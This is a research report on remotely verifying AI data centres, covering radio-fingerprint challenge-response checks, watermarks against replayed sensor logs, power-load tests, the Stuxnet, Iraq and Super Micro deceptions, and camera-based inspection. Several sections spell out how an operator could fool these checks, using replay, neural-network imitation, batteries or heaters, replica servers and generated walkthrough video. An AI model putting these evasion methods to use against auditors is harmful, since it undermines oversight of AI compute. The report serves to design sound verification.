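One antenna in the room transmits a signal, and another measures how much of it arrives at each frequency. The waves take many routes, reflecting off the walls and everything in the room, and reinforce or cancel one another when they meet. Moving one object changes some of the routes and therefore the measurement. Motorised metal mirrors also change the routes, so the auditor can issue a new challenge by choosing new mirror angles, and the measured spectrum is the response.

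The protocol needs only one visit:

1. The auditor installs the antennas and mirrors, and the parties seal the room.
2. The auditor sets random challenges and records the responses. The operator must not learn this list.
3. From home, the auditor regularly sends a challenge from the list. The operator must return the response within a short agreed time.
4. If the response is close to the recorded one, the auditor accepts it and deletes that challenge so that it's never used twice.
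5. In between, the auditor sends the decoys mentioned earlier, which are random challenges that are not on the list.

The method works even if the operator runs all the equipment and reads every message, as long as only the undisturbed room can produce the right answer in time. Its security relies on the difficulty of imitating the room instead of on a secret key.

Each measurement takes 0.4 seconds, so an auditor could record the 8,760 responses needed for one real challenge an hour for a year in just under an hour. Two and a half days of measurement would provide enough responses for a real challenge every minute for a year, without any decoys. Such a long list would be useful only if the responses stayed stable all year, but Tobisch and colleagues measured their stability over four weeks.

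They built the system in a steel container 6 metres long, 2.2 metres wide and 2.1 metres high, which held empty steel drums. It had 20 aluminium mirrors, each with 200 possible positions. For each response, they measured the signal at 100 frequencies between 3 and 9 gigahertz, where the wavelength is between about 10 and 3.3 centimetres. They compared two responses *a* and *b* by their distance:

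*d*(*a*, *b*) = √( Σ (*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ)² )

Responses to the same challenge always differ somewhat because of measurement noise and changes in temperature and humidity. But over the four weeks, they differed much less than responses to different challenges did.

To test sensitivity, the researchers put one drum on a motorised table and moved it in steps of a quarter of a millimetre. They counted a change as detectable if it exceeded the average difference between repeated measurements by three standard deviations. On average, a movement of about 1 millimetre was detectable. Moving the drum by 7.5 millimetres changed the response as much as removing a drum.

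An auditor would probably need a less sensitive rule. If the noise follows a normal distribution, about one in 740 measurements of an undisturbed room exceeds this threshold, or about two a day at one challenge a minute. Requiring several failures in a row would prevent most of these false alarms, but would also give the operator a few minutes to disturb the room.

### How hard the room is to imitate

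The simplest way for an operator to empty the room and still produce the right responses would be to record every response beforehand. A mirror has to turn by about 44 degrees before the response changes reliably, so it has about eight useful positions instead of 200. Twenty mirrors therefore have 8^20, or about 10^18, combinations of positions. Measuring them all at 0.4 seconds each would take about 15 billion years.

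Building an exact copy of the room should also be hard, and the auditor can make it harder by bringing in irregular objects, such as balls of crumpled aluminium foil, just before the room is sealed. Tobisch and colleagues base this claim on physical reasoning and did not try to build a copy.

A full computer simulation of the container would have to solve for about a trillion unknowns within seconds. According to Tobisch and colleagues, this was about a thousand times more than the largest supercomputer simulations could handle in 2023. Faster methods trace individual rays, but they are approximate and suit simpler, less reflective spaces.

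The most realistic attack is to train a neural network to predict the responses. The researchers tried this with up to 1.28 million measured examples, collected over up to seven days. With 16 to 20 mirrors and about a million examples, the network's predictions were not accurate enough to fool the auditor. Its error fell steadily as the number of examples grew, and by extrapolating this trend, the researchers estimated that the attack would succeed with about 3 million examples for 16 mirrors (two weeks of continuous measurement) and about 11 million for 20 mirrors (eight weeks).

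The eight-week figure extrapolates to almost nine times the size of the largest data set they collected. It also assumes that better network designs would reduce the number of examples needed only by a constant factor. Even a constant factor matters, because a network that needed a tenth as many examples could learn the room in less than six days.

If the auditor's challenge takes 0.4 seconds of every minute, the operator can spend the rest of the minute taking its own measurements to collect examples. A 20-mirror system might therefore be safe for less than two months after a visit, unless the auditor prevents the operator from using it freely. The two estimates imply that the number of examples needed grows with roughly the sixth power of the number of mirrors, so a 40-mirror system might be safe for about eight years. This is only a rough guide, since both estimates are extrapolations.

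The check shows only that the room has not changed since the auditor's visit. If the servers were replicas when the auditor recorded the list, they would pass every later challenge. Radio waves don't pass through a closed metal case, so the auditor would have to look inside the servers before sealing the room.

### Fans, staff and repairs

Tobisch and colleagues name data centres among the possible uses, but a working server hall is very different from a sealed container of drums. An open door or a technician walking down an aisle would disturb the waves far more than a drum moving by a millimetre. Replacing a server may make the whole secret list useless, and the auditor would then have to return to record a new one. A hall measuring 30 by 20 by 4 metres also has almost 90 times the volume of the container, so a small change in one rack would affect a smaller share of the signal. Nobody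 seems to have measured how much sensitivity remains at that size.

*Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (Shaygan Tabar, Kortz and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence about fans. The researchers used radio waves to protect a single desktop computer with its case closed. They tried to detect a needle 0.3 millimetres thick that a robot pushed 20 millimetres into the case at 250 positions. Instead of mirrors, they used a reconfigurable surface, a circuit board with 64 small reflectors that can each return a wave either unchanged or inverted. The table shows the results with a fan running in the case.

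| Fan | Reflector settings | Alarm threshold | False alarms | Missed needles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Random | Set with fan off | 0% | 24% |
| On | Random | Set with fan off | 83% | 7% |
| On | Random | Raised to allow for the fan | 0% | 77% |
| On | Optimised | Set with fan off | 2.4% | 20% |
| On | Optimised | Raised to allow for the fan | 0% | 23% |

With random reflector settings and one fan running, the system either raised an alarm most of the time when nothing was wrong or missed three-quarters of the needles. The researchers then used software to search for reflector settings at which the received signal varied least while the fan was running. This restored performance to about the level with the fan off.

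The result is encouraging, but the case had one fan in a known place. A rack of servers may have dozens of fans, whose speeds change with the computing load, and 64 reflectors may be too few to cancel all their effects. Liquid cooling would remove some of the fans. Shaygan Tabar and colleagues built on work by Staat and colleagues, who had demonstrated radio tamper detection inside a running server 19 inches wide, the standard width for data centre racks.

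Another difficulty is that the desktop system protects against an outsider, who doesn't know which random reflector setting is in use. This makes it hard for the attacker to transmit a convincing false signal to hide the needle. At the best frequencies, fewer than 10% of such attacks escaped detection. In the remote check, however, the auditor has to send each setting to the operator, who then knows it. Shaygan Tabar and colleagues left to future work whether the responses would still be hard enough to predict. The auditor would also need many different settings that all suppress the fans, and the researchers suggest repeating the search to find them.

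Sealing each rack, or a small metal cage around a few racks, would solve several of these problems. People could walk past outside without disturbing the signal, and the space would be closer in size to the container. The doors could still let air through, because holes much smaller than the wavelength hardly affect the waves. The researchers drilled 250 holes for the needle in their computer's lid and found that they had a negligible effect on its radio shielding. The metal would also keep the auditor's signal from interfering with other equipment. Without this shielding, a sweep over several gigahertz may break radio rules, and a narrow signal detects less. In one test with a fixed reflector setting, the desktop system missed no needles with a bandwidth of 7 gigahertz but missed 77% with 20 megahertz.

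Repairs would then affect one cage at a time. Recording 1,000 new responses takes less than seven minutes, but an auditor must first check the contents in person. If a hall had 512 sealed racks and each needed opening once a month, about 17 would be opened each day. The auditor would need somebody permanently on site, which defeats the purpose of a remote check. The operator could instead leave broken servers in place until a monthly visit. If 1% of servers failed each month, about 0.5% would be out of use on average, which an operator might accept, though a job that needs every server in a rack would suffer more.

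### Random signals in cooling data

Even a perfect radio fingerprint does not show whether the servers are running. To check that, the auditor needs logs of power, temperature or cooling, which an operator can replay as easily as video. *Secure Control Against Replay Attacks* makes the same comparison between sensor data and video for industrial control systems.

Control rooms often look for faults by comparing each reading with a prediction. Take the temperature of the cooling water in a server hall. A model predicts the next reading from earlier readings and from the commands sent to the pumps. If *z* is the difference between reading and prediction, and σ² is the usual variance of *z*, the detector adds up the last *T* differences:

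*g* = Σ *z*² / σ²

For one healthy sensor, *g* averages *T*. The system raises an alarm if *g* exceeds a threshold. With ten readings, a threshold of 18.3 gives a false alarm 5% of the time.

Replay can get past this detector because old readings have the same noise and average as new ones. The prediction may not fit the replayed readings at first, but it is partly based on recent readings, so it soon follows them. Liu, Mo and Johansson give the exact condition for this in *Active Detection against Replay Attack*. Let *a* be the share of an old prediction that carries over into the next one. If *a* is between −1 and 1, the mismatch dies away, and the detector then raises the alarm no more often than when nothing is wrong. *Physical Watermarking for Replay Attack Detection in Continuous-time Systems* (2021) likewise concludes that the plain detector is useful against replay only when the corresponding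 system is unstable. For most cooling systems, *a* would probably be between −1 and 1, so the plain detector would not be useful against replay.

The physical watermark described earlier can expose such a replay, as Mo and Sinopoli first proposed in 2009. The controller adds a small random signal to its commands, for example by running the pumps slightly faster or slower than necessary. The real temperature responds to this signal. Replayed readings respond to the old random signal instead of the new one, so they no longer fit the prediction. For one sensor, the average of each term in *g* rises from 1 to

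1 + 2*b*²*q* / ( σ² (1 − *a*²) )

where *q* is the variance of the random signal and *b* is how strongly it moves the next reading. The factor of 2 arises because the replayed readings lack the effect of the new signal and also contain the effect of the old one.

If *a* is 0.5, σ² is 1 and *b*²*q* is 0.3, each term averages 1.8 under replay. Ten readings then add up to 18 on average, slightly below the threshold of 18.3, so the detector would miss the replay more than half the time. Over 40 readings, the average total under replay is 72, while the threshold for 5% false alarms is only about 56, so a weak signal can work if the auditor waits longer.

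Adding the random signal makes control less precise. Engineers often score a controller by adding up how far the system strays from its target and how much effort the controller uses, so a lower score is better. Liu and colleagues show that the signal raises this score in proportion to *q*. The average of *g* under replay also rises in proportion to *q*, so doubling the variance of the signal doubles both the benefit and the loss of performance. Mo, Chabukswar and Sinopoli (2014), in *Detecting Integrity Attacks on SCADA Systems*, looked for the signal that gives the best detection for a given loss of performance, and checked their results in simulations. Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues, in *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems*, simulated a replay attack on four connected water tanks, using a random signal that raised the score by 30%. A server hall could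 probably lose less performance, since servers tolerate small changes in water temperature.

The method has a serious weakness for an auditor. Weerakkody and colleagues assume that the attacker can't read the commands sent to the equipment, but a data centre's operator runs the pumps and can read every command. The operator could calculate how the temperature should respond and add that response to old readings. Liu and colleagues report that other researchers found the original scheme fails against "cyber-physical adversaries", which are more capable than the attackers it was designed for.

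Weerakkody and colleagues suggest attaching an extra system whose behaviour keeps changing according to a secret key. In their simulation, an attacker who knew the real plant but not the key was detected, while one who knew both was not. An auditor might use a sealed box on the cooling pipe, with a valve and sensors that follow a secret pattern. The operator would see the valve's effects but would find it harder to work out what the box's other sensors should read. No one seems to have tried this in a data centre.

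### Silencing a sensor's own probe

Some sensors, such as ultrasonic meters, radar and laser range finders, send out a signal and measure what comes back. *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors* (Shoukry, Martin and colleagues, 2016, extending a 2015 paper) describes PyCRA, a check for such sensors. The sensor stops transmitting at random moments, usually for a few milliseconds. Nothing should come back during these pauses, so if the sensor still receives a signal, someone else is transmitting.

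An attacker who notices the silence can stop transmitting too, but no hardware stops instantly. In one example, the attacker's signal took 2 milliseconds to disappear. The sensor's own signal faded 15 times more slowly, which could have hidden the attack. PyCRA therefore uses a model of the sensor to predict how its own signal should fade, subtracts that prediction from the measured signal, and raises an alarm if too much remains. The sensor can also send a weak signal for a while before going silent, so that the attacker takes longer to notice the change.

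Shoukry and colleagues demonstrated PyCRA on magnetic sensors, like those that measure wheel speed in cars, and on radio-frequency identification tags. They assume the attacker can't touch the sensor or its software and that the object being measured is genuine. Neither assumption holds if the operator owns the sensor. An auditor's sealed meter would satisfy the first assumption but not the second. For example, an ultrasonic meter on a cooling pipe could use PyCRA to detect a false echo from a device clamped to the pipe, but the operator could still pump water through the pipe without cooling any servers.

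PyCRA also doesn't work on ordinary thermometers and power meters, because they send out no signal that the auditor could switch off. To challenge a power meter, the auditor has to change the load.

### A computing load on request

There seems to be no published test in which an auditor asks a data centre to run a random pattern of computing load and then looks for that pattern in the power readings, so the following figures are invented for illustration.

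Suppose a hall has 200 servers that draw 10 kilowatts each when busy and 3 when idle. The auditor picks 20 servers at random and divides ten minutes into 60 slots of ten seconds. The 20 servers must run at full load in 30 randomly chosen slots and be idle in the other 30. The auditor announces whether a slot is busy or idle only when it begins. The hall should draw 140 kilowatts more in the busy slots than in the idle ones.

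Other jobs make the hall's load go up and down as well, typically by 100 kilowatts from slot to slot. The auditor compares the average of the 30 busy slots with the average of the 30 idle ones. The typical error in this difference is

100 × √(1/30 + 1/30) ≈ 26 kilowatts

A live log from the hall should therefore show a difference of about 140 kilowatts and a replayed log about zero, each give or take 26. If the auditor accepts any difference above 70 kilowatts, a live log fails about 0.3% of the time and a plain replay passes equally often. Real error rates would probably be higher, since thousands of chips working on one training job may raise and lower their power together.

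An operator that controls the log can add the pattern to last month's figures, as it could the single 10-kilowatt step described earlier, so the meter has to be outside the operator's control. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models such a meter, which takes 20 readings a second, and points out that power supplies, distribution equipment and possibly energy storage lie between the chips and the meter. Ten-second slots are long enough for the pattern to pass through most filtering by this equipment, but they are easy to imitate with a battery, because 140 kilowatts for ten seconds is only 0.39 kilowatt-hours.

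The cooling water's temperature can help expose the battery. If the hall's two megawatts of heat warm the water by 10 degrees Celsius, an extra 140 kilowatts used in the racks should warm it by another 0.7 degrees, whereas power stored in a battery produces little heat there. However, if most of the temperature change takes about five minutes, a ten-second slot changes the temperature by only 0.02 degrees, while a ten-minute slot changes it by 0.6. Sixty of these longer slots would take ten hours instead of ten minutes.

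Electric heaters in the racks would pass both tests. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) notes that even for a whole facility, the size of the load alone is a poor guide to what is using the power, since a steady 10 megawatts could equally belong to a factory or a large hospital. Baker and colleagues suggest putting meters closer to the servers, which would show which rack responded but not whether it contained chips or heaters.

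The auditor could also send a calculation with random inputs in each busy slot and check some of the answers. A heater can't calculate, so the operator would need real chips somewhere. Those chips could be in another country, though, because sending the inputs and answers over a network takes a fraction of a second. Running heaters in the hall and real servers elsewhere at the same time would be expensive, but an operator who wanted to hide the chips' location could do it.

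A detailed record of the electric current might distinguish a heater from a chip. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) describes measurements on a single Nvidia H200 chip, taken ten million times a second with a coil around the supply cable. From these, software could tell AI training from other work with 97% accuracy, including for models it had not seen before. The researchers also tried four ways to disguise training as inference, the ordinary running of a finished model. For three of the four, software trained on the other disguises detected the hidden training at least 99% of the time. They did not test heaters disguised as chips, and a heater with fast electronics might copy a recorded current. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) also relies on measurements from one H200, so it is uncertain how well such methods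 would work across a hall.

The test would use little computing time if the 20 servers were otherwise free. At 150 tests a year, each server would lose 25 hours, which together is 0.03% of the hall's annual capacity. If using them for the test stopped a training job that used the whole hall, the loss would be ten times as large, plus the time needed to restart. The operator could avoid stopping the job by slowing all the servers slightly in the random pattern, but the change in power would then be smaller and the test would take longer.

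Passing the test would be weak evidence of what the other 180 servers were doing. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used measurements on Nvidia A100 chips to calculate how much hidden computing a power record could fail to rule out. The worst case was 116% of the declared machines' capacity. They also found a schedule that used the same energy as the declared work and hid at least 41%. The worst case fell to 5.9% under their strictest conditions, which included letting the auditor rerun the declared work and compare the results.

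## Known cases of deceived monitoring and inspection

Real deceptions are useful to study alongside laboratory tests, because in a laboratory the researchers decide what the attacker can do. When the Stuxnet malware sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, it falsified the sensor readings. In Iraq in 1997, UN inspectors lost sight of equipment that their cameras were supposed to watch. In the Super Micro case, US prosecutors allege that inspectors looked at replicas of AI servers. Only the Super Micro case concerns AI hardware, and the alleged staging took place in warehouses, not in a running data centre.

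### Recorded readings at Natanz

The Stuxnet malware attacked the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) describes two attack routines, of which only the earlier one replayed recorded data. That routine took over the centrifuge protection system's industrial controllers, stored 21 seconds of normal sensor readings, and repeated them in a loop while it raised the gas pressure. The control-room screens would have shown normal operation, and the alarm software would have stayed silent because it used the same readings. The security company Symantec also found this replay function in the code (*Stuxnet 0.5*).

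The better-known later routine, which changed the speed of the centrifuges, suspended the normal control program, so any speed reading held in the controller's memory stopped updating. Centrifuges normally run at a constant speed, so a frozen reading looked correct. Many accounts attribute the replay to this routine, which Langner calls a misconception.

The plant's monitoring didn't expose the malware. In 2007 somebody submitted the early version to VirusTotal, a shared malware-scanning service, but no antivirus company understood what it was. In 2010 a Belarusian antivirus company found the later version, which was easier to notice because it spread by itself and used several previously unknown flaws in Windows. Analysts recognised the early version only afterwards, and Langner thinks they might never have found it otherwise.

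It is still unclear how much damage Stuxnet did. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, a major problem directly affected at least 11 groups of centrifuges between November 2009 and late January 2010. Langner cautions that any trouble at the plant in 2009 could have had another cause. Up to 10% of the centrifuges failed each year even in normal operation. One of the attacked controllers handled up to 984 centrifuges, so its operators would have expected about eight failures a month and would probably not have noticed a few more. Servers also fail routinely, so a dishonest data centre operator could blame many oddities on ordinary failures.

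A challenge-response check during the attack should have exposed the replay. If an engineer had briefly opened a valve that normally lowers the pressure, the reading would not have changed, because the malware ignored the normal program's commands and kept repeating old data. Malware designed to expect such a check might have calculated a plausible response, a weakness that also limits physical watermarks when the attacker can read the commands. A pressure gauge not connected to the controller would have avoided this problem.

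Simple software might also have caught the loop, because real readings contain noise that never repeats exactly, whereas a 21-second loop repeats about 171 times an hour. An auditor could check power logs and video for exact repeats with almost no effort, but this would not detect a recording longer than the attack, which would not need to repeat.

Occasional random checks would probably have missed the later speed attack. It ran about once a month, alternating between 15-minute and 50-minute runs, for a total of about 6.5 hours a year. With 150 brief checks a year, the chance that at least one would coincide with an attack is about 10%.

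The deception at Natanz fooled the plant's own staff, who wanted to know the truth and could go anywhere in the building. Langner notes that they could have heard the centrifuges slow down and speed up again if they had taken off their protective headsets. A remote auditor of a data centre has no such access, and the operator would be the one deceiving them.

### Cameras facing sandbags in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations set up a special commission, UNSCOM, to eliminate Iraq's weapons of mass destruction and make sure Iraq didn't rebuild them. UNSCOM used cameras and air samplers to monitor "dual-use" equipment, which has civilian uses but could also make weapons. In the autumn of 1997 Iraq objected to Americans on the inspection teams, and from 3 November it stopped inspections altogether, according to the Acronym Institute.

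Two days later, UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, told the Security Council that Iraq had apparently moved significant pieces of monitored equipment out of the cameras' view and might also be tampering with the cameras (Los Angeles Times, *Official Suspects Iraq of Using Halt in Inspections to Hide Equipment*). In UNSCOM's *Letter dated 5 November 1997 from the Executive Chairman* (1997), he added that because Iraq had blocked the inspectors, they couldn't verify that nobody was using such equipment to make weapons.

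Iraq admitted moving equipment but denied tampering with any camera. *Letter dated 6 November 1997 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i* (Hasan, 1997) relays a reply from Iraq's foreign minister, who said Iraq had moved the equipment to protect it from a possible American attack, would return it later and would not misuse it in the meantime. He said one UNSCOM camera was damaged when a rocket engine exploded during a test.

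The next day Butler said that people were still obstructing the cameras. According to the United Nations' *Press Briefing by Special Commission on Iraqi Disarmament* (1997), cameras that had shown relevant equipment one day showed sandbags the next, and UNSCOM didn't know whether the equipment was behind them or somewhere else. Some sites had gone dark, and Butler's deputy, Charles Duelfer, said that "when they turned the lights back on, there was nothing there".

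The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because somebody can obscure a camera's view by switching off the lights or piling up sandbags, without touching the camera. The same dispute could arise in a data centre if an agreement forbids only tampering with the equipment. The agreement should also require the operator to keep the agreed view clear and lit.

The pictures were probably genuine. They showed darkness and sandbags because that was what the cameras were facing, and the inspectors noticed within days. The inspectors then needed to visit the sites, but Iraq prevented them from doing so on 6 and 7 November.

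Iraq also stopped inspectors from changing a cassette that collected air samples at one site. The air samplers could have provided evidence of chemical activity even in the dark, but only if somebody took the cassettes to a laboratory. Both the cameras and the air samplers depended on Iraq letting inspectors in, although they otherwise seem unlikely to fail for the same reason. A backup for cameras in a data centre should therefore report remotely. A power meter that sent signed readings to the auditor would keep working in a dark hall, although the operator could still cut its connection.

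Butler worried most about how quickly Iraq could use the missing equipment. At his briefing on 11 November, he mentioned two fermenters that Iraq had removed from biological sites (United Nations, 1997). He said that, based on Iraq's own figures, they could produce significant quantities of a biological weapon within a week. He said inspectors couldn't check whether Iraq was doing this, but he didn't claim that it was. Iraq had by then blocked inspections for more than a week, so older footage could no longer rule out production.

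By mid-December, Iraq said it had returned everything. UNSCOM's *Letter dated 17 December 1997 from the Executive Chairman* (1997) confirms this for the facilities that inspectors had visited by then. They had found no evidence of misuse, apart from one possible case at a chemical facility that was still under investigation. Iraq had not supplied all the information UNSCOM had requested about the removals. The cameras had shown that equipment was missing, but the inspectors had to reconstruct what had happened to it from visits and incomplete records.

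A tamper-indicating seal on each machine might have helped. If operating the machine would break the seal, an intact seal when the machine was returned would be evidence that nobody had used it. Such a seal wouldn't suit a server that is supposed to run every day, but it could work for spare servers in storage.

### Replica servers in warehouses

According to the US Department of Justice's account of the March 2026 indictment in the Super Micro case, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. The defendants and their partners allegedly had many of them repacked in unmarked boxes and shipped to China, including at least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025.

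Prosecutors say that the defendants put out replicas for an audit by the manufacturer's own compliance staff in August 2025, and later reused some of them for an inspection by the US Department of Commerce. Before that inspection, one defendant and a broker allegedly transferred labels and serial-number stickers to the replicas and their boxes. The auditors needed to see the right number of objects with the right appearance and serial numbers, which the replicas would have provided. Avellar and Grunewald add that, according to the indictment, one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

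The incentive to build replicas was large. At a hypothetical $1,000 each, 5,000 replicas would have cost $5 million, or 0.2% of the price of the servers.

Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer", pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) lists four conspiracy counts: violating export controls, smuggling goods, defrauding the United States and obstructing justice. The indictment announced in March had only the first three. According to AsiaOne, the indictment alleges that Sun helped stage the replicas in December 2025 and made false statements to a Commerce Department officer. AsiaOne doesn't attribute these claims to his plea. The plea is strong evidence that a smuggling conspiracy existed, but it doesn't establish every detail of the alleged staging.

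Sun's plea also doesn't establish the guilt of the other two defendants, Super Micro co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who denies the charges, and Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a former sales manager in Taiwan. Super Micro is not a defendant. According to Constantin, the company said in August that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme. The plea seems to be the latest court event, and Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* gives 8 September 2027 as Sun's expected sentencing date. A trial of Liaw could test the claims about the replicas in public.

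It isn't clear from the public statements how investigators first discovered the scheme. Investigators have surveillance footage that, according to the Justice Department, shows Sun and the broker preparing the replicas. The department published stills from it but didn't say who owned the cameras. A live view on the day of the inspection would have come too late to show this preparation. Recordings from the preceding days would have shown it, but the auditor would have needed to obtain them and notice that two people handling boxes in a warehouse were doing something unusual.

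Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the credentials of the people they meet, test whether the equipment works and examine labels for signs of tampering. Testing equipment is probably the most useful of these, because a non-working replica can't run a calculation, even if its label is convincing. A power log would have been little help in a warehouse, because real servers also draw no current while boxed.

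The inspectors wouldn't have needed to test every server. If half of a large stock consists of replicas, testing five servers chosen at random gives a 97% chance of finding at least one replica. If only a tenth are replicas, it takes 29 tests for a 95% chance. The inspectors must choose the servers themselves, or the operator could set aside a few real ones for testing. Checks built into the chips could let inspectors run the same test remotely.

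An auditor who visits twice could also attach their own numbered, tamper-indicating tag to each server on the first visit. If a server's tag was missing or its serial number was different on the second visit, someone would have to explain why.

### The same checks in all three cases

The table shows how four kinds of check would probably have performed in the Super Micro case, assuming the prosecutors' account is true.

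| Check | Natanz | Iraq | Super Micro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect liveness check during the deception | Exposes the replay | Flags the lost view, but can't locate the equipment | Passes, because the replicas are really there |
| Continuous signed record | Exposes old readings if the sensor signs and dates them | Shows when the view was lost | Shows the replicas being prepared, if a camera covers the area |
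| Separate measurement | A second pressure gauge shows the rise | Air samples help only if someone can collect them | Power readings don't help with boxed servers |
| Hands-on inspection | Finds broken centrifuges, but perhaps not the cause | Shows whether the equipment is there | Exposes replicas if inspectors switch them on |

A perfect liveness check would have revealed the sabotage at Natanz by giving the auditor true readings. In Iraq and at the warehouse, it would only have shown the auditor a current picture of sandbags and replica servers. Asking a technician to switch on a server would have exposed a replica, but that request tests the server itself as well as whether the picture is current.

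The continuous record works better against staging because conspirators need time to prepare the scene. Its value depends on covering the loading bay and storage areas as well as the racks. If the servers never reached the building, cameras in the hall would not show them leaving, so the auditor would also need footage of deliveries.

### Deceptions that nobody has discovered

Three selected cases can't show how often operators deceive auditors. All three became public, so they provide no information about deceptions that stayed hidden. There could have been three attempts that all came to light, or 300 attempts of which 1% did. The second possibility is plausible because a copy of the early version of Stuxnet sat in a malware collection for about three years before anyone found even its successor.

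Court cases don't provide a reliable rate either. Constantin reports that a week before Sun's plea, US prosecutors charged a California man with sending $300 million of AI servers to China. More charges may mean that smuggling is increasing or that investigators are looking harder. Many smugglers may also never need to deceive an inspector.

Auditors could estimate how often they miss deceptions by arranging staged ones. Suppose a separate team, with the operator's consent, stages 50 deceptions at random times without telling the reviewers, and the reviewers catch 45. The estimated detection rate is 90%, but with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be from about 78% to 97%. The result would apply only to the kinds of deception the team had thought of, and a real operator might think of others.

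## Proposals for AI data centres and how far they have been tested

Several groups have proposed cameras for AI data centres. Some would use the pictures to check whether chips are missing, while others would use cameras mainly to guard the instruments that would supply most of the evidence.

### What the cameras would do

Avellar and Grunewald looked for methods that the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, could introduce within about a year. They describe two kinds of video inspection. In a remote inspection, fixed cameras show the hall to the auditor over an encrypted connection that the auditor controls. In a walkthrough, a data centre employee carries a camera and follows the auditor's directions. Walkthroughs are meant for buildings where fixed cameras aren't feasible, or for following up a warning from another check.

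In both, the company first sends the auditor its export licence, a list of serial numbers, a map of the racks and its shipping records. During the session, staff show the outside of the building, the server rooms, the rack labels and the serial numbers, and send screenshots from the software that manages the equipment. The auditor then compares all of this with the records. BIS or accredited private auditors would carry out the inspections, but no accreditation scheme existed when Avellar and Grunewald wrote.

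Avellar and Grunewald propose that each fixed camera hold an identity certificate, a credential stored in its hardware. They say this lets the auditor confirm that the footage comes from that camera and was not recorded in advance. The certificate can confirm the source as long as the camera's key is safe. But the claim that it rules out prerecorded footage is too strong unless the camera also refuses to sign images from other sources, which Nikon's camera failed to do. Avellar and Grunewald would prefer cameras like the IAEA's, but these are not on sale. They suggest a commercial model made by Axis, which has a security chip and certificates, but they could not confirm that it adds the time and location to its footage.

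They rate both kinds of video inspection "medium", meaning the method gives meaningful assurance but a sophisticated actor could evade it. They rate on-site inspections "high". The adversaries they considered range from brokers who resell chips to well-resourced bodies linked to a state. They based the ratings on their own judgement rather than tests. The "high" rating probably assumes that inspectors switch the equipment on, since prosecutors allege that the Super Micro conspirators prepared their replicas for an on-site inspection.

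*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), considers agreements between rival states and expects international inspectors to install their own cameras instead of using the operator's. Both sides would also monitor the doors through which chips enter and leave, similar to the monitoring of missiles under the START nuclear treaty. The paper estimates that this could be ready in less than two years.

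The MIRI report also proposes using cameras to monitor the network cables. To prevent large training runs, an agreement could divide a data centre's chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to everything else. A group could still answer users' questions, but it couldn't exchange data with other groups fast enough to train a large model together. The cameras would show whether anyone had added a cable. However, one way to protect the operator's secrets is to record at a resolution too low to show labels, such as one pixel per centimetre, and that would hide most network cables too.

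The system proposed in Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper also from MIRI, relies mainly on network taps, devices that copy the data passing through a cable. Cameras, other sensors and possibly guards would monitor who enters the building, which devices they touch and whether the taps are still wired correctly. Cankaya thinks this physical monitoring is necessary because nobody is likely to build equipment soon that is fully tamper-proof against a highly capable adversary.

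Aarne (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, proposes combining tamper-evident cameras with signed proofs from the chips. Outside parties could view the cameras and verify records produced by the building's door controls. Aarne says that much of the technology exists only as a patchwork, and that governments can't require it or make agreements about it until precise standards exist. Baker and colleagues also want sensors and network taps around the chips, and list tamper-proof server enclosures among the technologies that engineers still have to develop. They call for pilot programmes and teams that try to defeat the proposed systems.

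The walkthrough is the proposal most vulnerable to synthetic video, because the auditor relies mainly on the pictures and fooling the camera may be enough. When a camera guards a network tap, an operator that fools the camera still has to defeat the tap.

### Synthetic walkthroughs

In Avellar and Grunewald's scheme, the company would supply the camera for the walkthrough. The camera would have to meet official specifications, but the operator would still hold it and might be able to feed generated images into the call.

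The most relevant software is the video world model, which generates video continuously in response to commands such as "move forward" or "turn left". Google DeepMind announced its latest model, Genie 4, on 27 October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model*. Google says in *Genie 4 is now available on the Gemini API* that the model generates 24 frames per second at 720p, a resolution common in video calls, and that users can change the scene by typing while it runs. Runway claims the same speed and resolution in *Introducing GWM Worlds 2* (2026), with no preset limit on session length. If the companies' figures are right, an auditor can no longer assume that generating a walkthrough takes longer than filming one.

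Google adds an invisible watermark to everything Genie 4 generates. An auditor could look for it, but a dishonest operator would probably choose a model without one.

Openly available models can be much slower. In *WorldProbe*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested ten of them on Nvidia A100 chips. Based on their reported times, the models took between about 1.5 and 22 seconds to generate one second of video. An AI data centre's operator may have newer chips and many more of them. Other models already run in real time, including *ReWorld* (2026) and *DreamForge-World 0.1 Preview* (2026), which needs relatively little computing power.

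The models still have trouble keeping a scene consistent when the camera leaves and returns. In *WorldProbe*, a software agent steered the camera through generated scenes for up to three minutes. When the camera left a place and came back the same way, the rough layout sometimes survived but surface details were lost. The scene was often entirely different if the camera came back from a new direction. Objects also split, vanished or appeared twice. In *DreamForge-World 0.1 Preview*, new trees appeared after the camera had turned away and back. In a generated server hall, the auditor might notice that the cables on a rack had changed colour when the camera returned to it.

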